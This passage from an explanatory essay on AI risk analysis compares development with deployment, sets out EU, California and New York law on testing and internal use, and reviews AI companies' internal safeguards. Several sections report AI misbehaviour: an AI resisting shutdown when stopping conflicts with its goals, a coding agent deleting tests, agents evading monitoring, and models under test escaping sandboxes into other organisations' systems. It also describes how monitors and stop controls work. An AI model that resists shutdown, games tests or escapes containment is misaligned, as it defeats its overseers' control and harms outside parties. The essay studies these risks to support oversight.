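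These limits keep the analysis manageable, but they leave out part of the problem in one of its scenarios. In that scenario, an AI system has goals its designer did not intend, and it obeys a command to stop only when stopping does not interfere with them. An operator has to take this as given. The bank could reduce the agent's permissions, but the goals came from training, and the people who did the training are not in the analyst's model. A second control structure, for development, would prompt the analyst to ask which tests could have revealed the problem and who had the authority to delay the release. A further difficulty arises if the system can also modify its own training, because the process the operator supervises is then doing part of the developer's work.

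Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with two other methods in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. They studied a coding agent that a frontier laboratory (one that develops the most capable models) uses on its own code. They reconstructed a generic laboratory from company documents, legislation and research, assumed that it already had monitoring, code review and some sandboxing, and asked what risks remained. By loss of control they mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

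The first method, STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), checks an early description of a system for missing controls. Carlucci and colleagues assembled such a description from published safety frameworks and related sources, and found about 50 points where it was incomplete or inconsistent. Four control actions, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting the agent, had no named person or team to carry them out. The documents named someone who could temporarily expand deployment before a full audit, but nobody who could similarly reduce it. They note that companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally without publishing them. An outsider still cannot confirm that an incident report would reach anyone who could act on it.

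They used STPA to examine how existing controls could fail. In one scenario, the safety team orders the agent to shut down only after it has produced something harmful, because the company's decision procedure is slow or the warning is stuck in a queue. Such a delay is a realistic concern. They cite a 30-minute review delay in OpenAI's account of its own monitoring, and note that both OpenAI and Anthropic describe reviewing an agent's session after it ends, when engineers may already have merged the code.

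The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), looks for harm that arises from ordinary variation in people's work when every control functions as intended. It produced four patterns:

- Safeguards loosen together under the same pressures. Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that have found nothing, and reviewers have more code to read.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
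- The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard by which people and tools judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, or before it, and end up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

The second and third patterns involve both development and operation. Replacing the model is a development decision that weakens a safeguard in operation. When the agent's own code becomes the standard for judging it, the results of operation affect later tests. An analyst who looked at only one context would see only half of each problem, even though everything happens within one company.

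These findings are candidates for investigation, since nobody observed them happening. FRAM relies on watching how people actually work, but the study used public documents, which describe how people are supposed to work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it does not cover an agent that tries to evade monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they decline to rank the results by likelihood or severity without operational data. The study is good evidence that tracing responsibility and feedback raises questions that testing a model would not, but it does not show how often the answers are bad. To find out, Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies disclose figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number and age of permission exceptions, with the sensitive details going only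 to a designated auditor.

### Sorting risks by time

A simpler way to keep the contexts apart is to record when each risk occurs, as Slattery and colleagues do in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Their March 2026 paper covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and they could classify 1,480 of those risks by cause and timing. The shares have not changed since the earlier version, and applying them to the classified risks gives the approximate numbers below.

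| Timing | Meaning | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | 13% | 190 |
| Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | 62% | 920 |
| Other | The risk spans both phases, or the source gives no clear time | 25% | 370 |

Under the coding rules in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), the "other" category includes both risks that span the two phases and risks whose source never mentions timing. The definition on the repository's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, mentions only the lack of a clear time, so a visitor could easily assume that the whole quarter of risks coded "other" is vague about timing. But data poisoning spans both phases, because it begins in the laboratory's training data and does its damage at the bank. Communication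 between developer and operator matters most for risks of this kind, yet a search for "pre-deployment" risks might miss them, and the category's overall share does not show how many of the roughly 370 risks span both phases.

The table counts the risks people have chosen to list, without measuring likelihood or severity, so it does not show that operation is almost five times as dangerous as development. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to risks after deployment may lead people to miss threats from development itself. They also acknowledge that the timing categories simplify how companies work, since many deploy, monitor and retrain their models in continuous cycles. An analyst can avoid much of the problem by recording the stage where a cause arises separately from the stage where the harm occurs. For the poisoned training data, the analyst would record development for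 the cause and operation for the harm, without needing an "other" category.

### Does use determine risk?

Some researchers would organise the analysis around what people do with a model. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) call use "the primary determinant" of possible risks. If a model occasionally invents details in its summaries, this may matter little for a film review but a great deal for a legal contract. The researchers explain that developers used to train a separate model for each problem, so governing the model and governing its use were effectively the same. With a foundation model, another term for a general-purpose model, one set of weights can serve thousands of purposes.

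On this view, dividing risks by stage can misclassify hazards. The agent's habit of deleting tests is a minor nuisance when it is writing a program to choose music for an office party, and becomes a serious hazard only when it works on payments. An analyst might still file the habit under development, as a defect in the model, even though the laboratory cannot tell how serious the defect is by studying the agent alone.

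This is a good reason to judge which risks matter by how the system is used, but someone still has to discover them. Piorkowski and colleagues accept this, and their design requirements include mapping each risk to the parts of the system that contribute to it and to the lifecycle stage at which someone can identify it. Like BSA, they observe that no single party knows the whole system, and they add that people join and leave during its development. They therefore want those who know each part best to assess it while that knowledge is still available. They also note that a model's inherent risks remain when its use changes, so a company can reuse that part of the assessment.

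Both proposals require some separation between what people learn in development and what they learn in operation. The bank can best judge that a deleted test could be costly, but the laboratory can best measure how often the agent deletes tests across thousands of trial runs. Starting from use is also less helpful before the model is in use. If someone steals the weights during training, the laboratory has a serious problem before any customer has decided what to do with the model. An analyst can therefore use the intended purpose to select and rank many of the risks, and use the two contexts to decide who should look for them and who can act.

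### Who is missing from the analysis?

An essay on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, raises a different objection, that AI risk management concentrates on models and on the companies that develop or deploy them. Each company reduces the hazards in its own component, and nobody checks whether these efforts together reduce harm. The essay compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. The levee's failure was only one cause of the nearly 1,400 deaths, alongside weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure.

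The essay also argues that developers probably can't predict how people will use their systems. For example, very long conversations with a chatbot can make its safety training less effective. Carmakers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even when a contract forbids it. Similarly, the laboratory could not make the agent safe just by writing "a person must review every change" in the licence, because it would have to expect busy customers to skip the review sometimes.

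An analysis that keeps development and operation apart can still include actors other than the developer and the operator. Leveson's two hierarchies contain regulators, courts, insurers and associations of users, and the broad definition of an actor covers anyone who can suffer a harm. Including all of them, and what passes between them, comes close to the essay's first recommendation, to map the technical and organisational parts of the system that relate to a particular harm. The essay also recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own use cases, but not systemic risks, so it too assigns work according to an organisation's position.

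The criticism still applies to much of the existing work. Barrett and colleagues leave regulators and higher management out of their detailed analysis. Carlucci and colleagues draw their boundary around the developer's organisation and treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder. Both choices make the analysis easier, but neither model would include the bank's customers. Those customers may be the first to notice when the bank charges them twice, and staff at a consumer helpline may see the pattern before the bank or the laboratory does. An analyst should therefore check how outside complaints reach both the people who can stop the agent and the people who can retrain it.

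## Where does the law draw the line, and does it cover testing and internal use?

The laboratory has little reason to disclose a quirk it found in testing unless a contract or a law requires it to. A contract protects only the customers who sign one, so other people's protection depends largely on when a law begins to apply. Legislators have tied this to events such as a first sale or a first use. These events roughly match the line between development and operation, but they leave it unclear whether the law covers a developer's use of its own model or tests that affect people outside the company.

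### The events that bring the EU Act into play

The EU's AI Act starts to apply when a company places an AI system or general-purpose model on the market, or puts a system into service. In the definitions reproduced by the European Commission, "placing on the market" means first making a system or general-purpose model available on the Union market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use in the Union.

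The laboratory places the agent on the market when it first offers the agent to European banks. If the laboratory never sold the agent but gave it to its own engineers in Dublin, that might still count as putting it into service, because the definition includes "own use".

Both events count for systems, but for general-purpose models the Act mentions only placing on the market. This matters because the model's provider has the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The most demanding duties for systems apply only to high-risk uses. Repairing payment code probably isn't one of these, and the EU has postponed those duties anyway. So the Act could cover the laboratory's system but give the laboratory very few duties, unless the model inside the system also counts as placed on the market.

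### What stays outside

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The laboratory's training runs and sandbox tests would normally qualify. Recital 25, an explanatory passage reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, confirms that the exclusion includes research aimed at a product, but that the Act applies once the company markets the resulting system or puts it into service. The exclusion might cover every stage from planning to post-training or only some of them, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research.

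Article 2(6) contains a separate exclusion based on purpose, with no time limit. It covers a system or model, and its output, if it was built and used solely for scientific research. A model that researchers trained to have a hidden flaw, to study how to find such flaws, would be a good candidate. The software-writing agent would not qualify, even when a scientist was using it, because the laboratory built it for general use. Recital 25 keeps any other system used for research within the Act.

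The exclusion may be narrower than scientists expect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their paper's code or models on platforms such as GitHub may be liable under the Act.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. Such a test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 covers tests in a regulatory sandbox, while Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems elsewhere, under a plan that sets out details such as the test's duration, the population involved and the monitoring.

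A two-week trial of the agent on the bank's live payments would be hard to classify under these rules. Because the trial happens in real conditions, the laboratory could not rely on the exclusion for testing. If the agent is not high-risk, Article 60 would not apply either. Outside a regulatory sandbox, the laboratory would be wise to assume that the trial puts the agent into service.

The European Union's July 2026 amendments (Regulation 2026/1744) changed parts of Article 2 but left its two exclusions and the definitions of the two triggering events unchanged. They also made real-world testing available for more systems. Article 60, which previously applied to listed high-risk uses such as recruitment, now also applies to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including machinery, if a national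 or other relevant authority agrees to the plan.

The amendments also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This authority covers the company as both provider and deployer. If the laboratory's use of its own agent falls within the Act, the AI Office would therefore supervise that use, and could inspect the laboratory's premises in the Union or order access to the agent.

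### Does internal use count?

Pistillo argues that the Act usually covers internal use. On this reading, research and testing before internal deployment stay outside the Act, which begins to apply when the company makes the system available to its own staff for real work. The only internally deployed systems left out would be those that qualify as purely scientific. Pistillo calls this an open question and gives four arguments for this reading.

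The best of the four relies on the words "own use in the Union". The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish internal from external users, and it has no general exception for internal use. If the laboratory gives the agent to its Dublin engineers to maintain its software, that looks like supplying a system for own use and for its intended purpose.

The Act also applies to deployers in the Union, and a company can be the deployer of its own system. Providers and deployers elsewhere are covered too if people use the system's output in the Union. A laboratory that ran the agent only in California but sent the resulting research to its Dublin office might therefore be covered. The Act would be much harder to apply to a laboratory with no European staff, customers or users of the output.

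The remaining route is to treat internal use as placing on the market. Pistillo reasons that "commercial activity" can include use in a company's own business, since supply does not have to involve a sale. This is the least natural reading, because few people would say a company has marketed a tool by giving it to its own employees. Pistillo concedes that the reading is open to doubt and would erase most of the difference between the Act's two triggering events.

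The main argument against covering internal use is that "putting into service" does not apply to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, model providers' duties should apply once the model is on the market. A laboratory could therefore accept that the Act covers its internal agent as a system but deny that it has any duties yet for the model inside it.

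Pistillo replies that laboratories rarely use a model on its own. They build it into a system with tools and permissions, which Recital 97 also covers. Under the recital, when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". On this argument, giving the agent to the Dublin engineers puts a system into service, so the model is placed on the market and the systemic-risk duties apply. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be odd, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

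However, the same recital contains an exception that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties for models "should in any case not apply" to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exception limits the rule about integration. The exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that internal deployment always brings the model under the law. A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it, though this helps neither side much because both rely on the same recital.

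The European Commission takes a middle position in its guidance. It counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use either is essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. The laboratory would probably meet the first condition if its engineers depended on the agent to keep the banks' service running, but probably neither if they used it to tidy up meeting notes.

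The Commission's test is harder to apply when the agent is used to design the next model, because no customer depends on that work yet but a future product may consist mostly of it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes such automated AI research as one of the most consequential uses a provider can make of its internal models.

A laboratory might also argue that a system designed to do AI research is exempt as scientific research. The Act does not define that term, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific when it is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It has a separate category for research aimed at products and processes, such as scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, training a small model to study hidden flaws would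 be scientific research, while using an agent to make a laboratory's training runs more efficient would be product research.

The comparison helps with clear cases, but scale is a poor guide to whether something is science. As Pistillo acknowledges, the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and does not make a product. Purpose is a better guide, but it is hard to establish in a company where a general discovery about training may soon improve its products. EU data protection law also describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. The phrase "AI systems or AI models" adds further uncertainty, because a laboratory might build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and argue that the system is exempt even though the model is not.

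The Act's text gives good support for covering internally used systems, but weaker support for covering every model inside them. Until the EU's Court of Justice decides, an analyst can reasonably assume that the Act covers a leading model if a company's products depend on it, but should record coverage as disputed if the model is used only for research.

### Duties that reach back into development

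The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool to help providers comply with the Act, seems at first to contradict the exclusion for development. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market.

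Under the commitments listed in the AI Act Explorer's *AI Act Documents*, signatories set criteria for acceptable systemic risk and use them to decide whether to proceed with a model's development, release or use. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, signatories carry out lighter evaluations throughout the lifecycle and a full risk assessment immediately before release. The Code also covers some internal activity. Pistillo points out that a signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

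The event that makes the Act apply is different from the work a provider must be able to show once it applies, and this distinction resolves most of the contradiction. The laboratory's training run may not trigger the Act by itself, but if the laboratory plans to release the model, it must start managing risk before the day of release. Some duties arise during training. For example, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and it may learn this long before the model is finished.

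This still leaves a gap for a model that a company never intends to release. If using the model internally does not count as placing it on the market, the Act imposes no model duties that the Code could help the company meet. Signing the Code would not close the gap, because the Code is voluntary and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The law might apply more easily to a model derived from one already on the market. Suppose the laboratory retrained the agent the bank already uses and tested the new version in a sandbox. Since the Commission counts such retraining as part of the same model's lifecycle, the AI Office could argue that the laboratory's duty to manage the model's risks never stopped. The laboratory would have a better defence if it had trained a new model from scratch.

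### What if a model causes harm while still under test?

These questions became practical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Read literally, Article 2(8) might exclude these incidents from the Act, because the models were being tested and the exclusion does not depend on whether a test goes well. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex (2026) that the law would need updating if the exemption were that broad. He argued that risk arises with "technological availability", not when the public gets access.

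Others think the current text is enough. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment and operates in the real world. The rule that real-world testing falls outside the exclusion could support this view, but the Act defines such testing as a test of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data and check compliance. An unplanned escape does not fit this definition well. Nor has the company supplied the system to anyone in the ordinary sense. The drafters provided for planned contact with the real world, and extending their rules to an accident takes some interpretation.

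One of the two more promising arguments for applying the Act is that the company was already using the model internally in a way that placed it on the market. The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". The objection is fair, because treating testing as market placement would leave little of an exclusion that expressly covers testing. The Commission would have a better case if staff were also using the same model for work that the company's products depended on.

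The other argument is that the provider failed in its continuing duty to manage risk. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument doesn't require treating the test itself as a release, but the Commission would still need to identify a model to which the duty already applied.

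Even if the AI Act did not apply, the companies would remain subject to other law. Recital 25 states that research and development must still comply with applicable Union law. The exclusion in Article 2(8) limits only the scope of the AI Act, so it does not permit a laboratory to break into someone else's server.

The Commission's inquiries have not yet produced an answer. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. By early September, according to MLex, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Constantin (2026), describing that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had voluntarily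 handed over documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the requests to leading providers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. This suggests that the Commission regards a laboratory's test environment as part of its risk management, whatever the status of an individual test.

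As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either company. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings as early as December, though they could be delayed until January. The sources also said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

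If the Commission finds an infringement, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, therefore somewhat overstates the limits when he says that fines are the AI Office's strongest power and that it cannot restrict models from the European market. Withdrawal would achieve little, however, if the company has not released the model.

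### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, avoids much of this argument by treating deployment and internal use separately. The law defines deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing the model with a third party mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count. The laboratory therefore deploys the agent by licensing it to the bank, but not by letting its own engineers use it or an outside evaluator test it.

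As Pistillo notes, SB 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to address catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage this risk. They must also send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

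SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about who must consider internal use, but it addresses much larger harms. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state might therefore never receive a report if the laboratory's agent escaped from a sandbox and copied files from a stranger's computer.

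Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments, under which it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 defined deployment more broadly than California does. It included using a frontier model as well as making it available to others, except as reasonably necessary to train or evaluate a model or to comply with the law. Under that definition, the laboratory's engineers would have deployed the agent by relying on it for their daily work, but testers running it in a sandbox would not have.

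That definition came close to the distinction a risk analyst needs, because it depended on why people were running the model rather than whether they worked for the developer. The amendments largely replaced New York's text with wording from California's law, so internal use should again count as a risk the developer manages rather than a form of deployment. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days.

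The table below shows how the three laws apply to the running example, assuming that the laboratory has staff and customers in the EU and is large enough for the American laws to cover it, and that its model is advanced enough to fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk.

| Step | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Normally outside, but the provider may have to notify the Commission, and the Code covers development of models for release | Partly: the safety framework applies before release | Partly, much as in California |
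| Sandbox test | Normally outside, with the same exception for risk management under the Code | Not deployment; the safety framework still applies | Not deployment; similar framework |
| Test that escapes the sandbox | Disputed; the Commission is assessing the 2026 incidents | Report required only for serious incidents that meet the definition | Similar, with a shorter deadline |
| Trial on the bank's live payments | Not excluded as testing; special rules apply if the trial qualifies | Deployment, unless the bank has the agent mainly to evaluate it | Probably the same as in California |
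| Use by the laboratory's engineers | The system is probably covered; the model is covered on the Commission's reading if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights | Not deployment, but the developer must assess and manage catastrophic risk | Much as in California |
| Licence to the bank | Covered | Deployment | Deployment |
| The bank's daily use | The bank is a deployer, with few duties unless the use is high-risk | No duties for the bank as a user | No duties for the bank as a user |

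## What changes when the developer is also the operator?

When the laboratory's engineers begin to rely on the agent for their work, the laboratory becomes its operator as well as its developer. One company then controls the weights, the permissions and the off switch, which would make it convenient to analyse development and operation as a single context. This situation is common. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues observe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that frontier companies use their most advanced models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities for cyberattack, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes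 an even more capable model that was unreleased in August but "heavily used" by Anthropic's staff to write software and generate training data.

### The same company in a different setting

Often the same people also develop and operate the agent. A researcher at the laboratory might look for mistakes while adjusting the agent's training on Monday, then ask the agent to repair the training software on Tuesday, when a deadline makes the researcher reluctant to find any.

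Permissions change more sharply. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's models run in isolated environments during research. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk because the model's actions directly affect the systems the company uses for development and operation. The model's weights may be the same in research and internal deployment.

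The people at risk also differ. If a sandbox test fails, the testers lose some time. On the laboratory's network, the agent can affect colleagues who never chose it, such as payroll staff whose messages it can read. It can also affect the bank, even if the bank has declined to buy the new version, because the new version may be maintaining the servers that run the old one. An analyst can list the same company as developer and operator, but still needs a separate record for each role of the system's permissions and the people it could hurt.

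### What disappears with the handover

When a bank buys a model from a developer, its procurement staff can ask what the tests found and refuse to buy. A laboratory that uses its own model lacks this safeguard because there is no purchase to refuse, and the people who approve internal use probably answer to the same executives as the people who want faster research. A safety team can provide a similar check if it has the power to say no. At OpenAI, a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. This restores some of the scrutiny, but the reviewers are still part of the company whose research a refusal would slow down.

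It is also easier for a laboratory to skip writing down an agent's operating limits when it uses the agent in-house. To sell the agent, the laboratory would have to state its intended use in a manual or licence, but its own engineers learn this in conversation. The researchers who tolerated the deleted tests did so because a person would read every change. An engineer who joined last month may not know that, and if that engineer turns the review off, no contract settles who is at fault.

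A developer that uses its own agents internally also loses incident reports from outside. A bank that is a customer complains if it loses money, and may sue or tell a regulator. An engineer at the developer whose agent deletes a directory restores it from a backup and carries on. The company is both the injured party and the responsible one, so it has good reason to learn from the mistake and little reason to publish it. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for disclosure, and an internal advisory group decides when staff disagree. Anthropic has disclosed lapses of its own, including, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, but no customer or regulator could have made it if Anthropic had not.

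### What the developer gains

A company that uses its own model has the advantage of seeing both the model's training and its mistakes in use, and it can retrain the model after a mistake. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited in-house use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. The trial exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. By contrast, the laboratory that trained the bank's agent learned nothing from its currency errors, because the bank's programmers corrected them without telling it.

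The developer also has more power to stop the model. The bank can switch off its own agent, but not the copies that other customers are running. OpenAI's "Control Room", a central control for research workloads, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function.

However, full access does not guarantee full knowledge. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into another company's systems while OpenAI was not monitoring it. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on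 internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. OpenAI had the means to monitor the escaping model but did not because it misjudged the risk.

Leveson's account of control suggests why such an error matters more when one company is both developer and operator. Two separate firms each have their own understanding of the system, and differences between them may reveal a mistake. If the developer and operator share a single understanding, the same wrong belief can weaken the tests, the permissions and the monitoring at once.

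The company that orders a stop also bears the losses from it. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It acknowledges that the stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. OpenAI accepted the expense and delay only after a breach of someone else's systems.

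### How internal use could lead to harm

California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice all address the risks of internal use, though in different terms. Maheshwari and colleagues wrote their guide so that one kind of report could satisfy all three. The guide divides the problem into three risk factors, two threat vectors and a set of harmful outcomes. Any of these outcomes can occur when all three factors and at least one vector are present.

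One risk is an insider threat, such as an engineer at the laboratory who wants to use the agent to steal the bank's payment records. The theft would need a model that can find the records, an engineer with a reason to take them, and access that lets the agent reach them unnoticed. If the laboratory removes any one of these, the theft fails, so good limits on access can make up for imperfect screening of staff. An analyst can reason similarly about an agent that does damage without any disloyal employee, by asking what it can do, what it tends to do and what the laboratory lets it do.

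This way of thinking helps find the easiest place to intervene, but it can make the conditions look more independent than they are. A laboratory that trains a more capable agent will probably also trust it with more access, so a single upgrade may meet two of the conditions at once.

The guide gives key indicators to report for each of the six combinations of vector and factor. A company can generally limit these to its most capable or highest-risk internal model. It should write a new report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house, describing the safeguards and the remaining risk and arguing why the deployment is safe. The indicators on insiders are meant mainly for confidential submission to regulators. Confidentiality is sensible here because a public account of who has unmonitored access would help a thief, but it prevents the public from checking the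 insider half of the company's case.

Some of OpenAI's published targets would make good indicators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, its teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A regulator would also want to know how often the company meets these targets, which is close to what Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies disclose.

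### Is AI research a high-stakes use?

A laboratory's offices look much less dangerous than a power station. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, nevertheless list AI research and development as a high-stakes deployment context, alongside critical national infrastructure and the military. They work at Apollo Research, and their starting point is that nobody yet understands well how a model's capabilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. They therefore concentrate on three things outside the model:

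- The deployment context is the intended use combined with the specific environment.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world.
- Permissions are its authorisations to use them.

Under the first heading, they ask analysts to consider how a failure could cascade through connected systems. In AI research, that cascade can be unusually long. Suppose the laboratory's agent, while tidying the training software, accidentally disables a filter that keeps malicious code out of the training data. Nothing breaks that day, but the fault carries over into the next model, which a year later is writing payment software at a hundred banks.

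The other two headings lead to practical questions, such as whether the agent needs permission to start training runs. An agent repairing a test does not. If a task does require this permission, the laboratory should list everything else the agent could do with it, including training a modified version of itself, and then restrict it, perhaps by letting the agent propose a run that only a person can start. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions. The laboratory's staff are better informed than most users, but they are also the most eager to see the agent succeed.

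A laboratory should classify individual tasks instead of whole departments. AI research includes both drawing a chart for a paper in a closed folder and editing the training software, so it may be too broad a category. The playbook's definition of context partly addresses this, because it treats the two tasks as different uses in different environments.

A second objection is that release gives far more people access to the model, some of them malicious. This is probably right about deliberate misuse. But for misalignment, where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that catastrophic harm from external use is "unlikely compared with internal usage".

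The importance of internal use also depends on how much of the research AI is doing. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic thinks that self-improving AI may become a problem once AI has doubled the pace of progress. In August, the company judged that this doubling had not happened, but was less confident than before. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the question with extensive access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

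### Which safeguards begin when

OpenAI uses two kinds of trigger for its safeguards, the first of which is capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named Astra as its first Critical model because Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance.

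The second trigger, the stage the model has reached, has become more important since the July incident. In August OpenAI promised to revise the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The November document set out safeguards for each stage, which the table compares with those in Anthropic's August report.

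| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | No internet connection; several layers of isolation; monitoring of all frontier models; central stop | Sandboxing; monitoring that checks records afterwards |
| Before internal use | Safety review; tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | Review before internal deployment |
| During internal use | Classifiers against cyber and biological misuse, set as for the public; automatic review of risky coding actions; monitoring of all frontier models | Monitoring; sandboxing; classifiers that block actions; review of code changes |
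| Release | More safety evaluations; a published summary of results; outside tests of the most capable models; investigation of misuse across accounts | Strong safeguards against biological misuse, among others |

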